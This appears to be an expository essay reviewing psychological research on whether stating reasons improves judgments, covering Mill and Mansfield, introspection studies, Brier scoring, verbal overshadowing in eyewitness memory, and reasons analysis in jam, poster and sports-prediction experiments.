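# Does having to state reasons make judgments more accurate or less?

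## Kinds of reason-giving and how accuracy is measured

Courts, police forces, hospitals and forecasting tournaments all ask people to state reasons for their judgments. Stated reasons make a judgment easier for others to check. Many who favour the practice also expect it to improve the judgment itself, because someone who has to explain a conclusion should notice when it lacks support. Psychologists have tested that expectation for several decades and found that giving reasons made judgments more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. Their results are relevant to any field where people know more than they can say, and to whether people who estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence should have to argue for their numbers.

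An old argument against giving reasons comes from Lord Mansfield (1705–1793), a British judge and legal reformer. According to the philosopher John Stuart Mill (1843), in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, Mansfield advised a new colonial governor who had practical good sense but no legal training and had to preside in the colony's court. Mansfield told him to rule boldly, because his decisions were likely to be correct, but "never to venture on assigning reasons, for they would almost infallibly be wrong". Mansfield's exact words are uncertain. The online quotation collection WIST (2021) has a blunter version from an 1867 book by John Cordy Jeaffreson: "Your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong." Both books appeared long after Mansfield's death, and Jeaffreson's version describes correct decisions as possible rather than likely.

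The advice assumes, as Mill read it, that the governor draws on impressions from past experience and that any reason he offers is an afterthought. This is tacit judgment, which rests on knowledge that the judge cannot fully put into words. Mill's other example is a dyer, famous for fine colours, whom a Scottish manufacturer hired from England to teach his workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful, while the workmen weighed theirs. He could not convert his handfuls into weights, so he could not teach anyone his skill.

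Mansfield also assumed that a sensible man's general experience was good enough training for the cases before him. This assumption is the weak point of the story, because nobody recorded how often the governor was right. The advice also leaves out others with an interest in the reasons, such as the losing party or the next judge.

Of two judges with equal experience, Mill far preferred the one who could also explain his decisions, so he did not hold the governor up as a model. He reasoned that a reason stated in general form can be tested against counterexamples. He imagined a Roman under the good emperor Marcus Aurelius who expects the heir, Commodus, to rule justly too. If the Roman stops there, only events can correct him. If he asks what general rule would support his expectation, he comes up with something like "Roman emperors are just" and at once remembers Nero and Domitian. A legible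 argument, meaning a chain of stated reasons that another person can follow and check, lets other people look for counterexamples too. Mill conceded a drawback, which is that people go on trusting a general maxim after they have forgotten how weak the evidence for it was.

### Six acts under one name

"Stating reasons" covers at least six acts, and the governor explaining a ruling and the Roman testing a hunch are doing different ones. One act is describing what one perceived, as when a witness tells the police what a robber looked like. The witness offers no argument, but psychologists have found that describing a face sometimes makes people worse at recognising it later. This is an example of verbal overshadowing, a decline in recognition or other performance after putting the thing remembered or done into words. Another act is thinking aloud, as when a chess player says whatever passes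 through her mind while she looks for a move, without stopping to explain it.

In reasons analysis, an experimenter tells people to work out why they feel or think as they do before they give a judgment. A taster might have to list why she likes or dislikes each of several jams before rating them. People can also start from a possible answer, rather than their own attitude, and explain why it might be true. For example, a doctor might suppose that a patient has a blood clot, whether or not she believes it, and work out how a clot would produce the symptoms.

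Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone else, as when a loan officer must defend each approval to a supervisor. The last kind of reason-giving is the rationale, the written explanation that accompanies a forecast. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a ceasefire by March at 20% and add a paragraph on how often similar talks have succeeded. Writing it may involve several of the other acts, since she may examine why 20% felt right, imagine how a ceasefire could come about and worry about what readers will think. A result about jam tasters therefore can't be applied to her without further argument.

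The effect of stating reasons depends largely on whether people state them before or after the judgment is final. Mansfield's governor would be explaining a ruling he had already made, so his reasons could not make it more or less correct, though they could mislead readers or commit him to a bad rule in the next case. The jam taster writes her reasons first, and writing them can change which features of the jam she attends to. With accountability, merely expecting to give reasons can have an effect. A loan officer who will face questions on Monday may read the file differently on Friday.

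Judges often work in an order that falls between these. They say "it won't write" of a result that seemed right until they tried to justify it in an opinion. Here the reasons come after a tentative judgment but before the final one, so they can still change the outcome. In *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, the legal scholar Oldfather (2008) reviewed psychological research relevant to this practice. He concluded that writing usually improves a judicial decision or leaves it no worse. He expected exceptions mainly in complex, fact-heavy situations, where judges rely on a sense of context that they largely cannot put into words. He also raised the possibility that a judge who has written down one line of analysis may stop seeing others. He was somewhat cautious about these conclusions because most of the experiments took place in settings very different from a courtroom.

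### Stated reasons and actual causes

Mansfield's suspicion that the reason is an afterthought has experimental support. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People favoured pairs further to the right, and by the paper's account they chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

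Wilson (2002), in *Strangers to Ourselves*, later gave the full split as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. That comes to 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 people, so the rightmost pair was chosen 3.5 times as often as the leftmost. The shoppers usually said they had picked their pair for its knit, sheerness or elasticity, none of which could have distinguished it from the others. One woman, who was taking three psychology courses, said position had probably influenced her, though she had chosen the second pair from the left.

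Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have known what influenced them but not wanted to look silly. Another of their studies is harder to explain that way. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean-moon", which they expected to make more students say Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had.

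Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this position pick a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than identifying one through introspection. To test the comparison with outsiders, Wilson and two colleagues later had students record their moods every day for five weeks, along with possible influences such as sleep, and then estimate how strongly each influence had mattered. The students' estimates were no more accurate than those of strangers who knew nothing about them as individuals. Both groups thought sleep was important, but it was unrelated to mood for virtually every participant.

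The 1977 paper's claim that people may have "little or no" direct access to their higher mental processes went further than this evidence. Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and had asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event. They granted that people interrupted in mid-thought, or coached in introspection, might do better. Critics called the claims far too extreme, and Wilson came to agree in part. When a conscious train of thought produces a response, he wrote, the person has privileged access to the cause, and "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases". He still believed that people vastly overestimate how often this happens. Wilson and Dunn (2004) took a similar view in *Self-knowledge*, writing that introspection gives no direct access to the many mental processes outside awareness.

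A judgment can be correct even if the person misreports what caused it, as Mansfield expected of his governor. A stated reason can also be good evidence for a conclusion without being what led the person to it. If the ceasefire forecaster writes that such talks have failed eight times in ten, a reader can check the figure and use it, even if something else led her to forecast 20%.

### Measuring accuracy

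To test whether giving reasons makes judgments more accurate, an experimenter needs a standard to compare them with. The simplest standard is the outcome, such as whether the suspect was the robber. When the judgment is a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of accuracy, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so researchers need many forecasts.

Some judgments, such as which jam is best, have no outcome to check them against, so psychologists have compared tasters' ratings with those of experts. This method treats every disagreement with the experts as a mistake, which is reasonable for technical quality but doubtful for what a person enjoys. For choices that people make for themselves, later satisfaction may be the fairer test. Experimenters measure it by asking buyers some weeks later whether they are still pleased.

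However, satisfaction can change for reasons unrelated to the choice, and people remember their earlier opinions poorly. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high school students discuss busing, which meant transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools. A confederate of the experimenters argued against whatever view the group held. Most of the students who had favoured busing turned against it. On average, they then recalled having opposed it from the start, even though the experimenters had reminded them that their original answers were on file. A researcher who relies on later satisfaction therefore has to record the first judgment when people make it.

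In law, people can disagree about what counts as an accurate judgment. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on whether giving reasons changes the inclination to depart from a formal legal rule when the rule conflicts with fairness in the case at hand. Whether any such change makes rulings more accurate depends on whether the rule or fairness should prevail.

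When forecasters state probabilities and the outcomes are known, researchers commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives one of two options 75% and the other 25%, and the 75% option occurs, each probability is off by 0.25 and the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. If the other option occurs, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.5 each time, and complete confidence in the wrong option scores 2, the worst possible. Some researchers count only one of the two options, which halves all these figures, so readers need to know which version each study used before comparing scores.

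A forecaster cannot expect to improve her score under this rule by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *p* and she states *q*, her average score is 2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²], which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 75%, she averages 0.375 by stating 75% and 0.455 by stating 95%.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, such as guilty defendants from innocent ones, or events that will happen from those that won't. If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who says 30% every day has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.42. A second forecaster who says 90% on every wet day and 60% on every dry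 day separates the days perfectly, but he scores a worse 0.51 because it never rains when he says 60%. His forecasts are still more useful to anyone who knows this pattern.

### The judge, the report and the reader

"Do reasons help?" can therefore mean three things. The first is whether giving reasons makes the judge more accurate. To test this, an experimenter randomly assigns people to give reasons or not, has everyone judge the same cases and compares the two groups' accuracy.

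Giving reasons can also change what people report without changing how well they tell cases apart. Suppose the colleague with the 60% habit starts writing rationales, feels uneasy about defending such a high figure on a clear morning, and begins to say 20% on dry days. His score drops from 0.51 to about 0.06, a large improvement, but he is no better at telling wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a witness who grows more cautious after giving a description will pick fewer innocent people out of a line-up, and also fewer guilty ones, though she remembers the face just as well. An experimenter who counted only correct identifications would mistakenly conclude that her memory had been damaged.

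Testing whether reasons make readers more accurate requires a different experiment, in which some readers see only the judgment and others also see the reasons. Readers may become more accurate even if the judge did not, because a rationale can contain a fact they lacked or expose a mistake they can correct for. Reasons may also mislead them. Anyone who relied on the shoppers' comments about knit and sheerness would have paid extra for the stockings on the right, which were no better than the others.

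## Verbal overshadowing, or how describing a memory can impair it

People who rehearse something usually remember it better. The psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported an exception in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990). In one experiment, 88 people watched a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. For the next five minutes, half of them wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at eight photographs, including one of the robber, and either picked a face or said he was not there.

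Of the 44 people who had described the robber, 17 (39%) picked him out, compared with 28 (64%) of the 44 who had listed capitals. The difference is 25 percentage points, though psychologists often call it a 25% drop. In relative terms, the describers made about two-fifths fewer correct identifications. In another of the 1990 experiments, people described the robber straight after the video and then did a ten-minute task before seeing the line-up. Of the 37 describers, 18 identified him, compared with 27 of the 38 who had not described him.

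Groups this small give only a rough idea of an effect's size. For the experiment with the immediate description, the 95% confidence interval ran from less than 1 point to 44 points. Other laboratories then got mixed results, and some found no effect. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification*, combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found a small but statistically significant impairment. A later reanalysis of their data put it at about 12 percentage points, half the original figure. Even that may have been too high, because the published studies contained more significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that some researchers had not published their null results.

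### The 2014 replication

The editors of *Perspectives on Psychological Science* then organised a much larger test, which Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) describe in *Registered replication report*. Schooler helped write the protocol and supplied the original video and line-up. Thirty-one laboratories in ten countries registered their plans before collecting any data.

The organisers had meant to repeat the version in which people wrote their descriptions 20 minutes after the video, but the protocol mistakenly put the description straight after it. One laboratory noticed, and 22 laboratories then also ran the intended version. The organisers decided on this before anyone had analysed the first set of results. This gave them a large comparison of the two orders, with the same video, line-up and tasks.

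The impairment was much larger when the description was delayed. Among the 3,727 people in the immediate version, describers were 4 percentage points less likely to identify the robber (95% confidence interval 1 to 7). Among the 2,055 in the delayed version, they were 16 points less likely (12 to 20), and all 22 laboratories found a difference in the same direction. In the immediate version, no single laboratory's result ruled out zero, so the small effect was clear only when the organisers pooled the data.

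Changing the order of the tasks changed two intervals at once. In the delayed version, people waited longer before describing the robber, and they also saw the line-up immediately after describing him. Alogna and colleagues could not tell which change caused the harm. This matters to the police because witnesses rarely describe a criminal within seconds of the crime, so a harm that comes from describing late would affect most cases. A harm that depends on seeing the line-up within seconds of giving a description would affect few, since that rarely happens. Mickes (2016), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Eyewitness Memory*, noted that a real case usually takes at least several months from crime to trial, and she called for experiments with longer intervals.

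### Three explanations

Psychologists have proposed three explanations for the effect, which Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, call the content, processing and criterion accounts. On the content account, the description contains wrong or vague details, which the witness later relies on instead of her memory of the face. On the processing account, describing a face leads her to examine faces one feature at a time, when she would do better to take in the whole. On the criterion account, her memory is as good as before, but she has become stricter about how sure she must be before choosing anyone.

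One experiment that Chin and Schooler discuss shows that a description with bad content can do harm. The experimenters showed 240 students a photograph of a face and made some of them fill 25 numbered lines with a description, guessing if necessary. Only 27% of these students later picked the right face, compared with 42% of students who wrote no description. They picked a wrong face much more often than the students who wrote nothing (58% against 35%) and chose "not present" slightly less often (15% against 23%), which is evidence against Chin and Schooler's suggestion that such a hard task might have made them more cautious. Students who were warned to write only what they were sure of did best, with 63% correct. Those who received ordinary instructions did no worse than those who wrote nothing.

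Wrong details cannot be the whole explanation, though. In many studies, people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. In one experiment, participants who saw 13 faces and described only the last became worse at recognising the other 12. In another, people who described a car became worse at recognising a face.

These results fit a change in processing, as does an experiment by Macrae and Lewis, who used the robbery video but replaced the description with a task involving large letters made up of smaller ones. People who named the small letters were later worse at identifying the robber than people who had read an unrelated text, and those who named the large letters were better. Such a shift should also wear off, and some experimenters have found that a delay, music or a maze between the description and the test reduces or removes the harm. As Chin and Schooler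 acknowledged, the weakness of the processing account was that researchers had made surprisingly little effort to measure the shift directly.

The evidence for a stricter criterion comes mainly from Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), who added line-ups that did not include the culprit. Describers identified the culprit less often than the other participants when he was present (63% against 80%), but they also picked an innocent person less often when he was absent (48% against 77%). When Clare and Lewandowsky removed the option of answering "not present", the effect disappeared. But other researchers have found an effect even when participants had to choose a face, which a stricter criterion cannot explain.

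### Worse memory or more caution?

Both the 1990 study and the 2014 replication used only line-ups that included the robber. Mickes and Wixted (2015) objected in *On the applied implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"* that the results therefore could not show whether describing the robber worsened people's memory or made them more cautious about picking someone.

To see why, suppose the police show each witness a photograph of one suspect, who is guilty in 100 cases and innocent in another 100. Psychologists often measure discrimination with a statistic called *d′* ("d prime"), which equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). Here *H* is the share of guilty suspects whom witnesses identify, *F* is the share of innocent suspects they identify, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The formula assumes that feelings of familiarity are normally distributed, with the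 same spread for guilty and innocent faces, and *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Witnesses who are guessing have a *d′* of zero.

| Invented case | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | *d′* | Share of identified suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.5 | 86% |
| Description makes witnesses more cautious | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.5 | 90% |
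| Description makes memory worse | 45 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.2 | 82% |

An experimenter who tested only guilty suspects would see identifications fall from 60 to 45 in both cases with a description. But in the cautious case, the witnesses can tell guilty from innocent as well as before, and a jury should trust their identifications more. Identifications can become more trustworthy even when memory gets worse. If witnesses who gave a description identified 45 guilty suspects and 7 innocent ones, *d′* would fall to 1.4, but 87% of the people they identified would be guilty, slightly more than without a description.

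Alogna and colleagues had written that if describing a person substantially impairs recognition, identifications by witnesses who have given a description should carry less weight. Mickes and Wixted replied that this does not follow, and that psychologists should not advise the courts until they had tested line-ups with innocent suspects. They also noted that in the replication data, people who described the robber immediately later picked both him and the innocent faces less often than people who gave no description, which hints at greater caution. People who described him after a delay picked him less often but picked innocent faces about as often as those who gave no description, which suggests worse memory.

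In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Brent Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018) ran the missing tests in four experiments with 3,880 participants, using the original robbery video. About half of the participants were shown only innocent people. Two experiments used line-ups of six faces, and two used a "showup", in which the witness sees a single photograph. To separate caution from memory, the researchers compared correct and false identifications at every level of confidence.

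| Test | When people described the robber | Robber identified (describers / others) | Innocent suspect identified (describers / others) | Describers' discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | Immediately | 52% / 49% | 9% / 11% | No significant difference |
| Line-up | After 20 minutes | 38% / 62% | 7% / 9% | Worse |
| Single photograph | Immediately | 57% / 65% | 18% / 29% | No significant difference |
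| Single photograph | After 20 minutes | 43% / 68% | 17% / 25% | Worse |

People who described the robber were more cautious in all four experiments, as Clare and Lewandowsky had found. When they described him immediately, their memory showed no sign of impairment. When they described him after 20 minutes and went straight to the test, they were worse at telling him from innocent people. Greater caution therefore explains only part of verbal overshadowing.

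To find out why the delay mattered, the experimenters compared what people had written. Immediate descriptions contained more of the features that set the robber apart from the others in the line-up, such as the shape of his chin. The experimenters then gave each of 128 students who had not seen the video one description and asked them to find the robber among eight faces. Of the students who read an immediate description, 14% succeeded, compared with 3% of those who read a delayed one. This fits the idea that late describers write down generic features and then rely on them. But random guessing would succeed about 13% of the time, so even the immediate descriptions were of little use to a stranger. Brent Wilson and colleagues also could not rule out that people rely less on a description they wrote 20 minutes earlier. A change in processing would fit the results too, since the late describers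 had no time to recover from it.

Even when describing the robber had impaired memory, high-confidence identifications were about as trustworthy as those of people who hadn't described him. In the line-up experiment with the delayed description, 91% of describers' high-confidence identifications of a suspect were correct, compared with 95% of non-describers', a difference that was not significant. A juror would learn more from how confident the witness was at the line-up than from whether she had described the robber first.

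### Wine, golf and insight problems

Researchers have reported verbal overshadowing in memory for colours, voices, music and other things that are hard to put into words. Some of this work helps predict who is at risk. In a 1996 experiment that Chin and Schooler summarise, Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, either describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in untrained people who drank wine regularly. People who did not drink wine were unaffected, perhaps because they had noticed little that their words could distort. Trained tasters, who had the vocabulary to describe what they could taste, were also unaffected.

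The three groups may have differed in other ways, since people can't be randomly assigned to years of wine drinking. Melcher and Schooler therefore later trained novices to recognise mushrooms, teaching some to tell them apart by eye and others to classify them using concepts. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition in people with perceptual training and improved it in those with conceptual training. Ryan and Schooler (1998) found a similar pattern for faces, with the greatest impairment among people who were good at recognising faces but had lower verbal ability. However, they measured verbal ability only crudely, inferring it from school or college grades.

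Describing a physical skill can also impair it. In one experiment, golfers of low and intermediate skill practised an unfamiliar putting task until they reached a set standard. Some then described their actions in detail, while others did an unrelated verbal task, and everyone tried to reach the standard again. Describing the putt made this significantly harder for the intermediate golfers but not for the less skilled ones. The experiment did not test whether the same would happen to professionals who had spent years discussing technique with a coach.

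The evidence on problem solving is more contested. Insight problems are puzzles that people tend to solve through a sudden change in how they see them, such as working out why a coin stamped "544 BC" must be a fake. In 1993 Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks asked people to put their thoughts into words while solving problems. This reduced their success on insight problems but not on analytic ones, which people can work through step by step. Some later experiments found that thinking aloud did no special harm to performance on insight problems, so the 1993 result is weak support for the view that words interfere with creative thinking in general.

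Chin and Schooler also count an experiment on jam tasting as verbal overshadowing, but those tasters were analysing their reasons for liking a jam rather than describing a memory. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) also tested the effect of giving reasons, in an experiment on analogies. Participants rated how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs shared only surface details, such as names and places, while others shared an underlying structure. People who listed reasons for their ratings gave every pair a higher score and were worse at telling the structural matches from the superficial ones.

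### From faces to probabilities

None of these experimenters asked anyone for the probability of a future event. Their results are weak evidence that a forecaster will do worse if she has to explain her numbers, because her task differs from a witness's in ways that should make words less harmful. A face is hard to put into words, and a witness who writes "brown hair, medium build" leaves out most of what she knew. Much of what a forecaster knows about a possible ceasefire came to her in words and figures, such as news reports and the number of earlier talks that failed. She can also reread them, whereas the witness can't see the robber again.

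Describing a memory also lacks the main benefit that people expect from giving reasons, which is that it helps them find their mistakes. Mill's Roman found his because stating a general rule brought Nero to mind. A witness describing a chin states nothing that a counterexample could refute, so an experiment on faces measures one possible harm of using words but not the benefit that might outweigh it.

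The analogy with perception is closer when a forecast rests on tacit judgment. A diplomat who has sat through dozens of negotiations may sense that the current one is failing, but never have had to say how he can tell. He is much like the untrained wine drinker. If he has to write a rationale, he may fill it with generic points, such as both sides' public commitment to peace, and then adjust his probability to fit them. The timing would also be unfavourable, since forecasters often write the rationale just before settling on a number, much as the late describers went straight to the line-up. Mansfield's governor might face the same risk. Nobody has shown that diplomats or governors suffer this harm, but the wine, mushroom and golf results make it plausible enough to test.

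The analogies experiment is the closest of these studies to forecasting. To estimate the chance of a ceasefire, a forecaster often looks for a comparison class, a set of similar past wars, and checks how many of them reached one. She must judge which earlier wars resemble this one in ways that matter and which merely took place in the same region. The participants who listed their reasons became worse at this kind of distinction. However, they were comparing short stories written by an experimenter, and they did not learn whether their ratings were right. If a forecaster publishes her comparison class, readers can object that she has chosen the wrong wars.

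## Analysing one's reasons before choosing or predicting

In reasons analysis, people explain their feelings or opinions before giving a judgment. The best-known experiments on it are in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). Timothy Wilson had written the stockings paper with Nisbett, and Jonathan Schooler had run the robbery experiments. They suspected that people who look for reasons settle on those that are easy to put into words, and can make a worse choice than if they hadn't looked for reasons.

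### Jams and college courses

Wilson and Schooler had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that they had picked to cover a wide range of quality. Experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who produced a teaching version of the experiment. After the tasting, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. Everyone then rated the jams.

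Wilson and Schooler measured each student's agreement with the experts as a correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had, according to the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. A student who agreed with the experts except for swapping the best and third-best jams would have a rank correlation of 0.6, while swapping the best and fourth-best instead would give 0.1.

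The other experiment involved a choice with larger consequences. Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students about courses they could take the following semester. Some students analysed why they felt as they did about the courses, some rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. The standard this time was how students had evaluated the courses. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that matched those evaluations less well than the control group's choices did.

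### A change of weights

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is easiest to follow if a judgment is a weighted sum:

judgment = Σ (weight × attribute)

People judge a jam by scoring its attributes and giving some scores more weight than others, but they may not know what weights they use. When they look for reasons, they think of attributes that are easy to name and sound like sensible grounds for liking a jam. They then give those attributes more weight than before, and give less to attributes that are hard to describe.

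Suppose a student scores two jams for taste, texture and spreadability. Jam A gets 8, 6 and 4, and jam B gets 5, 6 and 9. When no one asks for her reasons, she cares mostly about taste and uses weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Jam A then totals 5.6 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 7.2, and jam B totals 3.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 5.6. When someone does ask, she finds spreadability easier to describe than taste, so she gives it more weight and taste less.

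| Weight on taste, texture, spreadability | Jam A | Jam B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

Her preference reverses even though she has made no mistake about either jam. If texture keeps its weight of 0.2, the reversal happens once the weight on spreadability passes 0.3. The model doesn't show that the new weights are worse, and they may be better if she will be spreading cold jam on soft bread every morning. The argument that analysing reasons does harm depends on the further assumption that people's usual weights serve them fairly well.

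Rating every attribute harmed judgments in a different way. Wilson and Schooler concluded that it made them more moderate, so that people saw less difference between the courses. Most options have good and bad points, which tend to cancel out when all of them count. In the middle row of the table, for example, the weights are spread more evenly and both jams score 6.4, so a trivial detail may decide between them. Among people who analysed their reasons, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings was no smaller than in the control group. They still had clear preferences, but these differed from the control group's.

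### Posters and regret

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues conceded in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993) that experts are a doubtful standard for someone's taste in jam. Their experiment therefore measured how satisfied people were with their own choice some weeks later.

Researchers showed five posters to 43 female undergraduates. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21 answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters. The experimenter said the study was over, unexpectedly offered each woman a poster to take home, and left the room while she chose.

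Twenty of the 21 controls (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 women who had analysed their reasons (64%). With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be between about 7 and 53 percentage points.

About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the women by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The five answers were combined into a scale with an average of zero, on which the controls scored 0.26 and the women who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26. The women who gave reasons had rated their chosen posters slightly higher than the controls did on the day of the choice, so their dissatisfaction developed later.

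The reasons the women wrote fit the idea of a change in weights. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. Yet the controls liked the paintings far more. It seems to have been easier to say what was good about the humorous posters than about the paintings. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated at 0.93 with the ratings she then gave. Wilson and colleagues suggested that once a woman had the poster at home and stopped analysing it, her usual way of looking at pictures returned and she came to regret her choice.

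This explanation fits less well with the scores of women who analysed their reasons but still took a painting. They should have had nothing to regret, but they scored −0.10 for satisfaction, against 0.23 for the controls who took a painting. The six women who had analysed their reasons, taken a humorous poster and answered the telephone were the least satisfied, at −0.45, as the explanation predicts. However, these subgroups are tiny, and the women sorted themselves into them by choosing a poster, so neither comparison can settle whether the explanation is right.

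### People who know the subject

Wilson and two colleagues had earlier found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. Knowledgeable people had more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons came to mind tended to support the view they already held. The poster experiment showed a similar pattern. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who analysed their reasons rated the paintings lower than the controls did (5.56 against 7.39 out of 9) and the humorous posters higher (6.08 against 3.63). Among women who had taken more art courses, the two groups' ratings differed much less.

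This evidence is only suggestive. The experimenters had no record of art courses for eight of the women, and the difference between the two levels of knowledge was not statistically significant for either the ratings or later satisfaction. Knowledge also made no detectable difference to which poster people took home.

Stating reasons does no harm when they support the original feeling, even if they are wrong. Someone who says they like a painting because of its colours will go on liking it, even if the colours have nothing to do with it. Wilson and colleagues also gave a can opener as an example of something easy to explain, because the plausible reasons for liking one are few and probably the real ones. They noted that people who concentrated on their feelings without trying to explain them did not change their attitudes in the same way.

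### Predictions with a right answer

*Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (Halberstadt and Wilson, 2008) distinguishes preferences, such as liking a sports team, from predictions, such as expecting it to win. A forecaster's probability is a claim about the world, so weighing the evidence differently can make it wrong in a way that a change of taste in posters can't be. Experiments on how analysing reasons affects predictions are much rarer than experiments on preferences.

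In the best-known study, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked people who considered themselves basketball experts to predict games in the American college championship. They used the eight games played when sixteen teams remained, in 1995 and again in 1996. One group analysed each game and listed three reasons for each prediction. The researchers told the other group to rely on gut feeling and avoid analysis. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on using statistics to predict the tournament, summarises the results. The people who gave reasons were right 65.2% of the time, and those who relied on gut feeling were right 70.4% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one extra correct prediction in every 19 games.

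Always picking the betting market's favourite would have been right 78.1% of the time. People who relied on gut feeling were about 8 percentage points less accurate than that, which is a larger loss than the roughly 5 points that others lost by giving reasons.

Halberstadt and Levine offered two explanations. One is that listing reasons brings specific facts to mind, such as a player's injury, and leads people to neglect the team's general record. The other is that picking winners is partly an automatic skill, which conscious thought can disrupt, as it can with riding a bicycle. The first has some support from Tina Kiesler and colleagues, who found that the people who knew the most about basketball were the worst at picking tournament winners. When asked for their reasons, they cited particular facts about the teams and made too little use of past results. If this explanation is right, the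 remedy might be for a forecaster to keep writing reasons but to write down the frequency in her comparison class first.

The experiment told the comparison group to avoid analysis, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without instructions. It also covered only 16 games. If giving reasons makes people more willing to predict upsets, it will lower accuracy in a year when the favourites mostly win and may raise it in a year when they don't. It is also hard to know how many similar experiments found no effect. Halberstadt and Wilson list a 1996 manuscript on reasons analysis and sports predictions that was still unpublished twelve years later.

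The psychologist Nalini Ambady reported that listing reasons also made people's ratings of teachers less accurate. In her earlier work, people rated college teachers after watching silent or very short clips of them, and their ratings agreed closely with those of students who had spent a semester in the teachers' classes. In a later experiment, which Newell and Shanks describe, one group rated the teachers straight after each clip, a second counted backwards in nines while watching, a third spent a minute listing reasons before rating, and a fourth waited a minute before rating. The group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three. Waiting did no harm, so the delay can't explain the result.

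Analysis can also improve accuracy, as it did for experienced doctors in a study by Silvia Mamede and colleagues, summarised in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014). When these doctors worked through complex cases with a structured tool, their diagnoses were 50% more accurate than when they diagnosed immediately. Novices were less accurate with the tool. This agrees with the finding that knowledge protects people from this effect, but the basketball fans who called themselves experts did worse after giving reasons. The difference may be that the doctors had trained for years, or that they followed a procedure while the fans wrote down whichever three reasons came to mind.

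In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown followed 150 people who forecast the scores of all 380 matches in a season of English Premier League football and could revise their forecasts before kick-off. The revisions tended to make the forecasts worse. However, nobody had to state reasons, and people chose which forecasts to revise, so this is at most indirect evidence about the effect of analysing one's reasons.

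### Doubts about the jam experiment

Newell and Shanks think people have drawn far too much from the jam experiment. One of their objections is that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinion of any, so they were partly explaining a fading and muddled memory. In an early version of the experiment, a few students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but this is weak evidence because there were only five of them.

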